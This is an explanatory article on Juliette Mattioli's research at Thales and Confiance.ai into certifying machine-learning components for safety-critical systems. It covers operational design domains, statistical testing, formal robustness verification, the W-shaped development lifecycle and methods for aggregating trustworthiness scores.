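# Juliette Mattioli on engineering and certifying machine learning in safety-critical systems

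## Critical systems and why machine learning does not fit their certification

Juliette Mattioli is a senior expert in artificial intelligence at Thales, the French defence and aerospace group. She works on machine learning (programs that learn their behaviour from data instead of following rules written by a programmer) in aircraft, trains, weapons and other systems whose failure can kill, and on the evidence that would persuade an authority to accept it there. She started out in 1990 with a thesis on pattern recognition at Thomson-CSF, the company that became Thales, according to Systematic Paris-Region's *Data Science & AI Hub*. Thales' *Juliette Mattioli* page now gives her title as "VP, Artificial Intelligence". According to CANSO's *Juliette Mattioli* (2024), she has also presided since 2019 over the data science and AI hub of Systematic, a cluster of companies and laboratories around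 Paris, and Systematic Paris-Region's *Carte d'identité 2026* (2026) still lists her in that post. She was president of the steering committee of Confiance.ai, a French research programme that ended in 2024.

Much of the work came out of Confiance.ai, which began in January 2021 as the technical arm of a state initiative on securing and certifying AI-based systems. Its purpose was to give industry methods and tools for building trustworthy AI into critical products. Mattioli and Gelin (2021), in *Methods and tools for trusted AI*, put the budget at €45 million over four years. The founders were nine companies, including Airbus, Renault, Safran and Thales, and four research bodies. By March 2024 the programme had 25 industrial and 17 academic partners, according to CEA-List's *Confiance.ai Day*. The roadmap that Mattioli and Gelin showed in 2021 went from low-criticality uses of data-driven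 AI to high-criticality uses of every kind of AI by 2024, including hybrids that combine learning with explicit rules or equations. The programme did not get that far. It mainly delivered a method for machine-learning components, according to the summary in IRT SystemX's *Towards the engineering of trustworthy AI applications for critical systems* (2024), and the partners left hybrid AI to follow-up projects. A non-profit, the European Trustworthy AI Association, has carried the results forward since 2025.

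Mattioli has written nearly all of this work with co-authors, and Thales published several of the texts as position papers. The company has a stake in whether machine learning can be certified. David Sadek, its vice-president for AI research, says in Thales' *Trustworthy AI* that more than a hundred of the company's products already contain AI.

A 2024 Thales position paper by Mattioli and her colleague C. Meyer defines a critical system as one whose failure can have serious consequences: environmental harm, substantial material damage, severe injury or death. Examples include nuclear plants, medical devices and bank payment systems. In *IA de confiance*, a set of slides for an October 2021 talk, Mattioli divides critical systems further. A system is safety-critical if its failure may injure or kill people, mission-critical if its failure may defeat some goal-directed activity, and business-critical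 if its failure could ruin the business that uses it. Obstacle detection on a driverless train, one of the uses on her slides, is safety-critical. A reconnaissance drone that returns without pictures has failed its mission without injuring anyone. One component can be both safety-critical and mission-critical, and in a weapon it often is. The distinction matters because civil certification is based on harm to people.

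### How conventional software earns its certificate

Pagetti (2022), in *DEEL AI Certification workgroup*, describes the certification of transport systems as the evaluation of an argument. The applicant has to convince an authority that the system complies with the regulations, and the accepted way to do this is to follow a mature standard. For software on civil aircraft, the standard is ED-12C, known in the United States as DO-178C.

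The V-cycle, which has been used for critical systems for decades, illustrates the logic of certification. Engineers work down the left arm of the V, from system requirements to software requirements to design to code, and then up the right arm, testing each level against the matching requirements. Suppose one requirement is to sound a warning when the landing gear is up and the aircraft is below 500 feet. The code implements this in a line with two conditions joined by "and". The developers record which requirement the line implements and which tests check that requirement. Then they measure which parts of the code the tests ran. If some code never ran, either a test or a requirement is missing, or the code should not be there.

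The requirements depend on what a failure would do. A safety assessment puts each piece of software at one of five levels, from A, where a failure could bring down the aircraft, to E, where it would not affect safety. Level A has 71 objectives, level D has 26 and level E has none. Tests must run every statement at level C, and at level A they must also show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. For the landing-gear warning, this takes three tests: gear up at low altitude, gear up at high altitude, and gear down at low altitude.

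The certification scheme assumes that, before anyone writes the code, someone can specify what the software should do for every input it will receive.

### Where a learned component breaks the chain

*Empowering the trustworthiness of ML-based critical systems through engineering activities* (Mattioli, Delaborde et al., 2022) explains why that assumption fails. The paper came out of Confiance.ai's first year, and its co-authors were from Thales, the French national metrology laboratory, the car-parts maker Valeo and the University of Caen.

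The first difficulty is specifying the inputs. An altimeter reading is a number within a known range, but nobody can list all the pictures that a camera for spotting pedestrians might deliver. Even a greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels has 256 to the power of 10,000 possible values, a number with about 24,000 digits. Nearly all of those images are meaningless noise, so the engineer also has to say which tiny part of that space counts as a street scene, including one in rain at dusk with a child half behind a parked van. Mattioli and colleagues restrict the problem by describing the conditions in which the component has to work, called its operational design domain (ODD).

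No one can write a rule that turns pixels into "pedestrian", which is why people use machine learning for the job. Developers supply examples of inputs with the right outputs, and training produces the algorithm. Mattioli and colleagues conclude that the data could count as detailed requirements for the component. This idea is useful because it means that a wrong label is a wrong requirement and that the data set has the same standing as a specification document. But a conventional requirement covers a whole class of cases, while a labelled picture covers only one, and the data don't specify what the component should do between the examples. Mattioli and colleagues also suggest that the model's structure and parameters could count as detailed requirements. This suggestion is weaker because the parameters are themselves the result of training. Checking the final code against them can show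 that engineers copied the model faithfully onto the aircraft's computer, but not that the model was right.

Without the written relation, traceability is lost too. Mattioli and colleagues say machine learning "frustrates" the link from requirements to system-level tests because training data have replaced a traditional design process. The link from requirements to code fails for a similar reason, though they do not say so explicitly. The code that runs a neural network is mostly a few loops of multiplication and addition, and is the same for a pedestrian detector as for a cat detector. What the network does depends on millions of numbers, none of which can be traced to its own requirement. Measuring which code the tests ran does not help much either, because a few pictures will usually run all of it.

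The remaining option is to test on many samples, and Mattioli and colleagues warn that a valid demonstration could need millions in the worst case. If a component passes *n* independent tests with no failure, a standard calculation puts its failure rate below roughly 3/*n* with 95% confidence. Supporting a claimed failure rate of one in a million therefore takes about three million samples, all representative of real use and correctly labelled. Formal proof and simulation might reduce the amount of testing needed, but in 2022 Mattioli and colleagues judged both to be at an early stage of research.

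In conventional software, engineers can trace a failed test to a requirement and a piece of code. In a learned component, Mattioli and colleagues point out, the fault may be in the data, the training program or the framework, which is the software library (such as PyTorch or TensorFlow) on which the training program runs. The data may contain wrong labels or differ between training and test, or an attacker may have tampered with them. The developer may have misconfigured the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the model's parameters. Several studies that Mattioli and colleagues cite have also found bugs in the frameworks. All of these faults can produce the same symptom, such as a wrong answer on a picture, and the cause is hard to establish because the stages depend on each other.

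The last issue is the gap between accuracy and robustness. Mattioli and colleagues define robustness as the ability to give correct answers in unknown situations or under attack, and they argue that it requires accuracy but that accuracy does not guarantee it. Their first example is overfitting, where a model has memorised its training data and goes wrong on anything new. This is not the best example, since a properly separate test set is meant to catch overfitting. Two of their other points are stronger. Engineers usually take the training and test sets from the same collection, so if the collection contains no snow, the model can score very well without anyone learning how it behaves in snow. An attacker can also make small changes to an input that force a wrong answer from a model with an excellent test score. Researchers have proposed many defences against such attacks, but Mattioli and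 colleagues note that new attacks have defeated some of them.

### A second diagnosis

The certification working group of DEEL, a French-Canadian research project, had reached much the same view a year earlier. Starting in April 2019, it brought together specialists in aeronautics, cars, railways and energy, and in March 2021 it published *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems*. In Pagetti's summary, the group started from the view that existing standards do not address products based on machine learning, especially the learning phase. It named seven main challenges, most of which match the steps above: specifying the component, the quality and representativeness of data, robustness, verification and explainability. This agreement gives the diagnosis some support, but the two diagnoses are not fully independent. Mattioli and colleagues cite the white paper and borrow a table from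 it, and all eleven desirable properties that the DEEL group listed appear on Mattioli's slides of October 2021.

The two differ on the remedy. The DEEL list begins with probabilistic assessment, the problem of connecting a model's error rate to the failure probabilities that a safety analysis needs. Mattioli and colleagues have no equivalent, but they add a pipeline with quality control at every stage, in which what the data engineers learn about the limits of the data informs the later evaluation of the model.

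Two of the DEEL group's trials suggest how much the difference matters. In one, the group replaced the look-up tables in an aircraft collision-avoidance system with neural networks. Pagetti calls this the simplest situation, because the tables supply the correct answers. In the other, the task was to recognise railway signals in camera images, where no such table exists. Pagetti reports that a development process was insufficient there, so the group also turned to statistical guarantees. If she is right, a component like the pedestrian detector needs a well-run pipeline, but that won't be enough to certify it.

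### Four properties

Mattioli and colleagues conclude that a critical system containing machine learning must be shown to have four properties to be safe and secure. Validity means that the system does everything it should and nothing else. Security means that it is robust and resilient under hostile conditions, such as decoys and cyberattacks. Explainability means that it can give justifications that a person can understand and that fit the context. Responsibility, which has no equivalent among the DEEL group's eleven properties, means that it complies with ethical, legal and regulatory frameworks.

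The list belongs to Thales as much as to her. On her 2021 slides it appears under the heading "Thales TrUE AI Strategy", a label the company had launched at the Paris Air Show in June 2019. TrUE stood for transparent, understandable and ethical. Thales acted because it recognised that AI had "a perception problem", as AINonline's *AI Is Opportunity Not Threat, Says Thales* (2019) put it, and the launch came with daily videos in what Breaking Defense's *Ethics At Heart Of Thales' AI Strategy* (2019) called a "unique marketing and outreach campaign". None of the three original words concerns whether the system works, but validity and security were on the list by 2021. More recently Thales has expanded the acronym as "Transparent, Reliable, Understandable and Ethical" and dated that version to 2019. However, "reliable" does not appear in the press reports from the launch, or in the account of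 TrUE AI that Mattioli and five colleagues gave in Thales' *End-to-End Trustworthy AI Engineering Lifecycle for Critical Systems* (2026).

The 2022 paper is also slightly inconsistent about explainability. Its conclusion lists explainability as one of the four things to demonstrate. A few pages earlier, the paper discusses a US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approach in which an applicant would show that a product has a few general properties, and it accepts that a model could then remain a "black box" if the safety assessment produced no requirement for explanations. The earlier passage seems more sensible. In later remarks in Thales' *Building Trustworthy AI for Critical Systems*, Mattioli ties explanation to the people who need it: the user, the designer who debugs the system and the auditor who certifies it.

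The other properties depend on validity, and in Thales' *L'Intelligence Artificielle de confiance* (2026) three other authors from the company call it the first principle of any AI deployment, in nearly the words of Mattioli's slides. Mattioli writes in the Thales article that a trustworthy product does its job, "everything it is supposed to do, and nothing more". "Nothing more" is a demanding requirement for a learned component, which has no equivalent of the coverage measurement that exposes unrequired code in conventional software. The FAA is less strict and allows parts of a product that its intended function does not need, provided that they have no unacceptable effect on safety. Under either standard, an engineer needs a statement of what the component is for and where it will operate before checking can begin. Mattioli and her co-authors likewise write in the 2026 Thales paper that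 one can establish a system's validity only for its intended use, that is, for its operating domain.

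## Specifying, building and verifying a learned component

If a learned component is valid only for its operating domain, its developers have to describe that domain before they can collect the right data. The development lifecycle that Mattioli and five colleagues published at Thales in January 2026 begins with this description. It is W-shaped, with two V-cycles in a row. In the learning V, engineers specify, train and check a model on a computing cluster or in a secured part of a cloud. In the implementation V, they build the model into the aircraft's or vehicle's hardware and check it again there.

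The W predates the Thales paper. EASA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, traces it to a 2020 project with the company Daedalean and set it out for applicants in December 2021 in *First usable guidance for Level 1 machine learning applications*. Kaakai, Dmitriev and colleagues (2022), in *Toward a Machine Learning Development Lifecycle for Product Certification and Approval*, then presented a lifecycle that was to become the core of a new aviation standard, AS6983. They also compared seven existing guidelines with their own list of objectives, and only three covered more than half of it. Fateh Kaakai also co-wrote the 2026 paper. Thales and Airbus jointly chair the European working group behind the standard, so Thales is helping to write rules that its own products will have to meet.

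### A layer between system and software

Makers of critical systems already have system engineers, who decide what the whole product must do, and software and hardware engineers, who build the parts. Mattioli and her co-authors add a layer between these two groups called algorithm engineering. They argue that models now perform functions too broad to pass straight to a programmer, and that data scientists work iteratively, which the existing, highly standardised processes do not provide for. EASA gives the more direct reason that the usual requirements-based methods cannot handle design that relies on learning.

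The new layer confines that problem. Engineers still write the requirements above it as they always have, and the finished model serves as a design specification for the work below it, where established standards such as ED-12C apply again. But engineers then have to show that the model is right entirely within the new layer, because the implementation V mainly checks the implemented copy of the model and how it runs.

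### From operating domain to data

As an illustration, take a camera that has to detect small drones near an airport. All the figures for it here are invented.

Engineers begin by describing the system operating domain. They start from the purpose of the whole system and cover every foreseeable operating condition, including rare events and risky combinations, such as low sun just after rain. Thales' *Maîtriser l'IA de confiance*, the French edition of the paper, points out that engineers already write such descriptions, but that AI needs more precise ones. Safety analysts use the description to work out what could happen if the model missed a drone, and they set a limit on the model's errors based on those consequences.

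Engineers then derive the component's requirements from the description and the error limit. For example, if a radar covers everything beyond two kilometres, the camera might have to report any drone wider than 30 centimetres inside that distance, within half a second and with at most one false alarm a day. In their 2022 paper, Mattioli and colleagues call for numerical requirements with tolerances, each leading to a requirement on the data, the model or both.

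Engineers next build the ODD from two directions. Working down from the system, they divide the camera's part of the operating domain into five attributes: distance, light, weather, background and type of drone. Four values for each attribute give 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations, so at 300 images per combination the team needs 307,200 images. EASA describes this method geometrically, with each combination as a box in a multidimensional space and engineers counting the data points in each box. It warns that the method may not scale. A sixth attribute with four values, such as the state of the lens, would raise the total to 1,228,800 images.

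Working up from the data, engineers check whether the list fits what the camera records. They might find gulls in a fifth of the footage although the list has no attribute for birds. Or the list might include drones at two kilometres in thick fog, where no camera can see them. They then have to remove that combination from the ODD, and the system engineers need another sensor for fog.

The finished ODD determines the data requirements, which cover the combinations to collect, the origin of the images, the quality of the labels and the separation between training and test data. For highly critical uses, EASA wants the test set sampled independently, ideally from real data, with synthetic images added where appropriate. It also distinguishes completeness from representativeness. A set with 300 images for every combination is complete, but if the airport has fog on only three days a year, the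 set does not represent the conditions the camera will encounter.

### Can an ODD be complete?

Nobody can show that an ODD leaves nothing out. EASA concedes part of this, saying that no one can codify all possible backgrounds in images. "Trees" is one value on the camera's list, but it covers an endless variety of pictures. A missing attribute is a worse problem. Aviation Week's *Daedalean Advances First AI Applications With EASA Project* describes an aircraft-detection network that mistook a traffic cone for a helicopter. Its training images had shown the Robinson R66, whose rotor pylon has a similar triangular shape. An engineer who listed every kind of weather, light and distance could still have left traffic cones out of the ODD.

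Mattioli and her co-authors reply that they claim validity only inside the domain, and the 2022 paper presents the ODD as a way to make verification tractable by excluding conditions that a human operator could handle. This works for a snowstorm at an airport whose ODD excludes snow, as long as runtime assurance detects the snow and switches to a fallback. It does not work for the cone, which may stand on the tarmac on a clear day when every condition in the ODD is met. The claim of validity is then false even inside the domain, and narrowing the ODD won't help unless someone thinks of cones. The pass through the data is a better answer, since anyone who looks at enough airport footage will come across a cone. How much footage is enough is a statistical question, which the team faces again when it tests the model.

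### Training and counting tests

Engineers choose an architecture, train it on the data, compare versions on the validation set and repeat. They then often shrink the model to fit a small computer. Pruning removes parameters, quantisation stores them with fewer digits, and distillation trains a small model to imitate a large one. EASA asks applicants to document these changes and assess their effect on the model's behaviour.

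EASA also asks for a quantified guarantee that the model will do about as well in service as it did in development. Learning theory offers one, based on the number of training examples *N* and on the VC dimension *d*, a measure of how flexible a family of models is. In the version that EASA prints, the gap between the two error rates stays, with 95% confidence, below

√((*d* · ln(2*N*/*d*) + 3) / *N*).

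For 307,200 images and a VC dimension of 100,000, which is low for an image network, the formula allows a gap of 77 percentage points, which makes the guarantee worthless. EASA accepts that such bounds are often too loose for large networks, and its interim alternative is a bound calculated from a large, separate test set.

The simplest of these is the 3/*n* rule. It holds because a component with failure rate *p* has a (1 − *p*)ⁿ chance of passing all *n* tests, and that chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. To support a failure rate below 1 in 100,000, the camera has to pass about 300,000 tests without a failure. If it fails once, the total required rises to about 474,000.

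The 307,200 images seem barely enough, and only if all of them are test images, independent of each other and typical of real use. Three hundred frames from twelve seconds of one flight are worth little more than one test. A good overall result is also weak evidence about each condition. For any one combination of conditions, 300 passes are only enough to put the failure rate below 1%. A camera that missed one drone in 200 in fog at dusk would still have more than a one-in-five chance of passing all 300 tests for that combination.

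When the model fails, the team goes back to the data or the training, which EASA warns may invalidate the test set. A new attempt could then need another 300,000 images. Four attempts would take more than a million, so the 2022 paper's worst case of millions of samples looks realistic.

### What a proof adds

Engineers also need to know how well the model works on disturbed images. *On Assessing ML Model Robustness*, by Awadid and Robert, describes Confiance.ai's procedure for testing this. Engineers add blur, noise or dead pixels to the test images, measure how far the model departs from its normal behaviour and compare the difference with a limit. If the difference is slightly too large, they can weaken the disturbance until the model passes. This shows how much disturbance the model can tolerate, but the model still fails any requirement that specified a stronger disturbance. Confiance.ai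 tried the procedure on weld inspection, demand forecasting and industrial visual inspection. The results are confidential, so outsiders cannot judge how well it worked.

A test covers one disturbed image, whereas formal verification aims to cover every image in a region. The property that researchers study most is local robustness. Mattioli, Sohier and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a holistic approach for AI trustworthiness assessment*, define it for a model *M*, an input *x*, a distance *d* and a limit δ:

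for every *x′* with *d*(*x*, *x′*) ≤ δ, *M*(*x′*) = *M*(*x*).

For the camera, *x* could be one picture of a drone and δ a change of two grey levels in any pixel. A proof would mean that no change of that size, whether accidental or made by an attacker, can turn a detection of this drone into a miss. It would not show that the original answer was right. Nor would it cover the drone seen from another angle, because that picture would differ by far more than the limit.

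Global robustness requires a similar condition to hold at every input in the domain, which is much harder, partly because no one can specify in pixels which images belong to the domain. Also, if small steps can turn a picture of a drone into a picture of a bird without leaving the domain, a useful classifier must change its answer at one of those steps. It then gives different answers to two nearly identical images, so it cannot satisfy the local condition everywhere. Mattioli and colleagues therefore use a weaker condition for the global case, in which nearby inputs must give outputs within a small distance ε of each other, and they say that even this may be unfeasible to verify. Proofs about individual pictures are not enough for operational approval in aviation, which, according to *Formal and Practical Elements* (2023), depends on demonstrating reliability over an entire operational domain.

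Even the local proof is difficult. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, describe the usual method, which pushes ranges of values through the network layer by layer. In their example, two inputs *a* and *b* lie between −1 and 1. One neuron computes *a* + *b* and another *a* − *b*, so each result lies between −2 and 2. The next neuron adds the two results to get 2*a*, which also lies between −2 and 2, but a method that treats the results as unrelated gets −4 to 4. The wider range still contains every possible value, but the overestimate can grow over many layers until the tool can only return "unknown". Better methods keep track of how the values depend on each other, or split the region into cases until each one is settled. For common networks the problem is NP-complete, and in the worst case the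 number of cases grows exponentially.

In *Robustness Verification*, Ducoffe (2024) checks the local stability of a small research network that predicts stresses in an aircraft structure from 216 load values. For 1,000 test points, she first ran attacks that search for a small input change with an unacceptable effect on the output, then a fast proof method, then an exact one on the points that remained. About 45% of the points were not locally stable. The attacks had found all of these, and the proofs confirmed that the rest were stable. This supports the advice of Awadid, Robert and Langlois in *MBSE to Support Engineering of Trustworthy AI-Based Critical Systems*, an account of how Confiance.ai modelled its engineering process. They recommend formal verification only after robustness tests have gone well, because it requires a lot of resources.

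In 2022 Mattioli and colleagues called formal methods an early-stage research topic. The methods have since matured, and the field has common file formats and an annual competition. Eight teams entered in 2025, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, and eleven in 2026. PyRAT, a tool from the French laboratory CEA List, where two of Mattioli's 2023 co-authors worked, came third. Yet Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, still call neural network verification "an open problem".

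Size is one reason. Vorobyov and Ilyushin report a complete proof for a large ResNet network on CIFAR-100, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel colour images. Each image has 3,072 input values, while a frame from a high-definition camera has about 6.2 million. The practical limit is memory on the graphics processor, which their method eases by splitting the network's parameters between two processors. Verification is more useful when a component has a few physical inputs, such as speed and distance, because engineers can then state a property over a whole region of flight conditions. The collision-avoidance networks in the DEEL trial are of this kind, unlike the drone camera.

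### On the target hardware

The implementation V turns the selected model into software or a chip ready for integration. Engineers may have to divide the model into parts to fit the hardware, which can be a standard processor or a specialised one such as Thales' own neural processor. They rerun the test sets from the learning V and add tests for worst-case execution time, delay, memory and power. At 25 frames a second, the drone camera has 40 milliseconds for each image, so a model that averages 30 milliseconds still misses the deadline if a crowded scene takes 60.

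The repeated tests should also catch regressions, faults that appear only after the move. If rounding makes 50 correct answers wrong and 50 wrong answers correct, the overall score stays the same, so engineers need to compare the answers image by image.

A proof about the model may not hold for the implementation either. Mattioli and colleagues already required developers to show that results from the model still hold after implementation. Many proof methods assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. Whether a borderline counterexample is valid can depend on the software and hardware that run the network. Ladner and colleagues found no way to remove this dependence, so the competition fixed one reference set-up. The alternative is to verify the program itself, including its rounding. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports that the success rate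 of software verifiers fell to single-digit percentages on whole networks. It puts the largest networks they could handle at about 64 to 512 neurons, far fewer than an image detector has.

### Adding rules and physics

Hybrid AI is meant to reduce reliance on data. In the Thales lifecycle, engineers choose points at which equations, geometry or logical rules inform the learned model, or the reverse. The drone camera could have a rule that rejects any track that jumps 100 metres between two frames, since no drone can do that. The rule is a few lines of ordinary code written to meet a requirement, so engineers can verify it with ordinary methods. Marko Erman, Thales' chief scientist, argues for the general approach in Computer Weekly's *Thales* on the grounds that data alone would link shark bites to ice cream sales, because both rise in warm weather. Thales executives also presented a radar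 classifier that they said identifies drones 35% better and gives 70% fewer false alarms from birds and urban clutter. The company's figures have no stated baseline or test conditions, and they do not separate the effect of the physics from that of the learning.

Computer Weekly reports that hybrid AI lets Thales prove scientifically that a system is reliable, but the lifecycle paper does not support so strong a claim. Mattioli and her co-authors say that existing standards already cover simple rule systems, but that complex reasoning engines, like learned models, need a new framework. For hybrid systems, they list interface tests, simulated scenarios and stress tests, and they admit that testing the interactions will require "innovative strategies". The drone camera example shows why the interactions need testing. Its rule can remove a false alarm, but it cannot recover a drone that the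 network never detected. If the network briefly confuses two real drones, the track appears to jump, and the rule discards a real threat even though the rule itself is correct.

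## How trustworthiness is broken into attributes and scored

By the end of the W-shaped lifecycle, the team behind the drone camera has different kinds of results: an error rate, a list of images for which a robustness proof succeeded, a worst-case delay and perhaps some operators' opinions of the camera's explanations. Confiance.ai wanted to combine such results into one assessment of trustworthiness. In the 2023 paper that set out the method, Mattioli and colleagues concede that nobody can measure trustworthiness in the strict sense. Measuring means comparing a physical property with a reference quantity of the same kind, such as a parcel's mass with a standard kilogram, and trustworthiness has no such reference. The 2026 Thales lifecycle paper repeats that "Trustworthiness does not have units". Delaborde (2022), a co-author from the French national metrology laboratory, had already told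 a workshop that many aspects of trust are subjective and ill-defined.

Mattioli and colleagues score trustworthiness because engineers have to choose between designs, and the attributes conflict. A more effective model may be less robust, harder to explain or too expensive. Engineers will make that choice with or without a score, but to calculate one they have to state how they made the trade-off. The researchers therefore use multi-criteria decision aiding, a family of methods for comparing options on several criteria at once, such as cars on speed and price. The resulting score measures how well an option satisfies a particular person or group. This fits their definition of trustworthiness, taken from a draft international standard, as the "ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way".

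In their method, engineers arrange the attributes in a tree, choose a metric for each leaf, convert the results to a common scale and aggregate them.

### The tree

The root of the tree is the overall evaluation, and the leaves are attributes specific enough to assess directly. The 2023 tree has four main branches. Technology covers accuracy, robustness, safety and security. Interaction covers usability and explainability. Ethics includes fairness and privacy, and the fourth branch concerns outside parties such as auditors and certifiers. Some attributes fit in two places. For example, explainability could belong to ethics or interaction, and Mattioli and colleagues admit that the programme's choice was arbitrary.

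The branches have also changed from year to year. *Combining Data-Driven and Knowledge-Based AI Paradigms*, a 2022 poster by Mattioli, Pedroza and colleagues, showed a tree with five groups, mostly named after engineering disciplines. *AI Systems Trustworthiness Assessment* (Awadid, Amokrane-Ferka and colleagues, 2024), a review that Mattioli co-wrote, has six: data quality, dependability, operability, robustness, explainability and human control. Some variation is deliberate, since Thales expects an aircraft to need different attributes from a car or a medical device, but products scored on different trees can't be compared.

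### A metric for each leaf

Data timeliness, one of the metrics in the 2023 paper, shows how a leaf gets its number:

timeliness = max(0, 1 − age / shelf life)ˢ

If the airport footage is 3 months old and has a shelf life of 12 months, it scores 0.75 when *s* is 1 and 0.56 when *s* is 2. Experts choose both the shelf life and *s*, so the score reflects their opinion of how fast the data go stale. The paper prints the formula without the floor at zero, but the floor is necessary. Without it, two-year-old footage would score (1 − 2)² = 1 when *s* is 2, the same as footage shot today.

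The metric for correctness is 1/(1 + *d*), where *d* is the distance between a recorded value and the true one, so the score depends on the unit. A label that puts a drone 2 metres from its real position scores 0.33 if the engineer enters the error in metres, but 0.998 if the engineer enters it as 0.002 kilometres. Completeness is the share of items that are not missing. A data set in which every image has its label scores 1 even if none of the images shows fog, so diversity and representativeness need separate metrics. Awadid and colleagues acknowledge that many data-quality metrics in use still lack a sound foundation.

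Explainability is harder to score. The 2023 paper calls it a qualitative attribute with no agreed method or scale, and the 2024 review lists several metrics that measure different things. Fidelity applies when the explanation is a simple model *g* that imitates the network *f* near one input. It is the average squared difference between their outputs, so zero is best. Faithfulness tests whether the parts of the input that the explanation marks as important mattered to the network's output. If the explanation highlights a drone's rotors, and blanking them out lowers the network's confidence from 0.90 to 0.30, the drop supports the explanation. If the confidence only falls to 0.88, the network was probably relying on something else. Usefulness is measured by asking users whether the explanation would help them.

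Usefulness and faithfulness scores can disagree, because operators may like an explanation that has little to do with how the network reached its answer. Awadid and colleagues warn that unfaithful explanations can hide a model's biases and create unwarranted trust. A high usefulness score is therefore worrying in a safety-critical system if faithfulness is low. A team that reports only one figure for explainability is choosing one of these metrics over the other.

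### A common scale

A utility function, *u*ᵢ, then converts the result for each attribute *i* into a number between 0, for total absence of the property, and 1, for complete satisfaction. The function has to reverse measures like fidelity, where lower is better, and reflect how much each improvement is worth. For the second task, Mattioli and colleagues recommend MACBETH, in which an analyst asks people to rate the difference between two levels in words rather than numbers, from "very weak" to "extreme". An airport operator might call the step from ten false alarms a day to one "very strong", and the step from one to none "weak". The method then looks for numbers consistent with all the answers, such as 0 for ten alarms, 0.8 for one and 1 for none.

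Confiance.ai's *ML-Trustworthy Evaluation Protocol*, which scored entries in a 2025 challenge on inspecting welds, set its scale differently. After a warm-up round, the organisers adjusted the scaling and weights using made-up solutions of known quality. They aimed for a solution with about 3% errors to score around 90 out of 100 on most attributes, and for one that always answered "unknown" to score around 10. This is a sensible basic check on the ranking, but a score of 90 reflects what the organisers regard as good, which may differ from what a safety authority would accept.

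### Aggregation, with two detectors

The last step combines the utilities into one score:

*u*(*x*) = *F*(*u*₁(*x*₁), …, *u*ₙ(*x*ₙ))

Here *x*ᵢ is the result on attribute *i*, and *F* is the aggregation function. Mattioli and colleagues set three conditions. *F* must give 0 when every utility is 0 and 1 when every utility is 1, and it must never fall when a utility rises. Many functions meet these conditions, and they can rank the same products differently. Take two invented drone detectors:

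| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Robustness | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Explainability | 0.20 | 0.65 |
| **Equal weights** | 0.683 | 0.683 |
| **Minimum** | 0.20 | 0.65 |
| **Choquet integral** | 0.57 | 0.675 |

With equal weights the detectors tie, because A's accuracy and robustness make up for its nearly useless explanations. The minimum depends only on the worst attribute, so B wins easily. The shape of the tree also affects the scores. If accuracy and robustness share one branch, explainability has another, and the two branches count equally, the same measurements give A a lower score of 0.56, while B stays at about 0.68.

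A weighted sum treats the attributes as independent, which Mattioli and colleagues call a major limitation. They propose the Choquet integral, which assigns a weight to each attribute and to every combination of them. In an example with three attributes, all three together have a weight of 1, accuracy and robustness together 0.5, and accuracy alone 0.4.

The calculation goes from the lowest score to the highest. All of A's attributes score at least 0.20, so that amount counts in full. Accuracy and robustness both reach 0.90, and the additional 0.70 is multiplied by the pair's weight of 0.5, which adds 0.35. Only accuracy scores higher, by 0.05, and its weight of 0.4 adds 0.02. A's total is 0.57. B's total is 0.675, which is 0.65 counted in full plus 0.05 × 0.5 for the pair.

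If robustness alone also has a weight of 0.4, the pair's weight of 0.5 is much less than the 0.8 their separate weights add up to. Rindone, in a thesis on such methods, describes this as redundancy between overlapping points of view. The lower weight is reasonable here because Mattioli and her co-authors had argued in 2022 that robustness requires accuracy, and a detector should not get full credit twice for much the same merit. When a combination weighs more than the sum of its parts, the attributes reinforce each other.

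This flexibility requires many weights. Three attributes need six, and the six main attributes of the 2024 review would need 62. *Mitigating subjectivity and bias in AI development indices* (2024) notes this exponential growth and describes a common simplification that allows interactions only between pairs of attributes, which would reduce the 62 to 20. *Stochastic Multiobjective Acceptability Analysis for the Choquet integral preference model* (2013) counts the need to supply the weights among the method's greatest drawbacks, along with the need for a common scale. The scale matters because the calculation for A subtracts an explainability score of 0.20 from a robustness score of 0.90, which makes sense only if 0.20 is equally unsatisfactory on both attributes.

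The 2023 paper did not get as far as choosing the weights for a real system. It describes aggregation as "work in progress".

### Tropical algebra

The next proposal, *Leveraging Tropical Algebra to Assess Trustworthy AI* (Mattioli, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2024), keeps the earlier steps but, according to its abstract, bases the aggregation on tropical algebra. It illustrates the approach by applying a methodology called RUM (robustness, uncertainty and monitoring) to machine learning.

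Tropical algebra replaces addition with taking the maximum, and multiplication with ordinary addition. So 2 "plus" 3 is 3, and 2 "times" 3 is 5. Another version uses the minimum instead. *Extending Eigentrust with the Max-Plus Algebra* (2019) had already used the maximum version in the study of trust, to repair a popular method by which software agents rate one another.

The minimum version shows why such an algebra might suit critical systems. An ordinary weighted sum multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results. Its tropical counterpart adds an allowance to each score and takes the smallest result. With no allowances, this is the plain minimum from the table. A team that cares less about explainability could give it an allowance of 0.3, which would raise A to 0.50 and B to 0.70. No amount of extra accuracy could then lift A above 0.50. The drawback is that real improvements may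 not register: without allowances, B scores 0.65 whether its accuracy is 0.70 or 0.95. (This example illustrates the algebra in general, not the construction in the 2024 paper.)

Work on RUM has since moved at least partly away from a single score. In *Introducing RUM*, Gonzalez, Cantat and Pasini (2025) announce new trust metrics, many of them "of non-aggregative nature". Martin Gonzalez also co-wrote the tropical algebra paper, but Mattioli did not take part in the 2025 paper.

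### Fatal weaknesses

The weld challenge calculated its final score as a weighted mean, not with the Choquet integral or tropical algebra. The weights were 0.3 for performance, 0.25 for robustness, 0.2 for detecting images outside the domain, 0.15 for handling uncertainty, and 0.05 each for generalising to new types of weld and handling gradual drift in the data. An entry with full marks on the first four and zero on the last two would score 90, about the same as the organisers' "good" reference solution, even though a factory that often introduces new types of weld could not use that entry.

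Mattioli and colleagues wanted something better than a weighted sum partly because they had seen this kind of problem. They also suggest a radar chart, which plots each attribute on its own axis and would make A's weak explanations obvious. They point out that the chart does not show how the attributes interact, but it is more useful than any of the totals for an engineer who has to decide what to fix.

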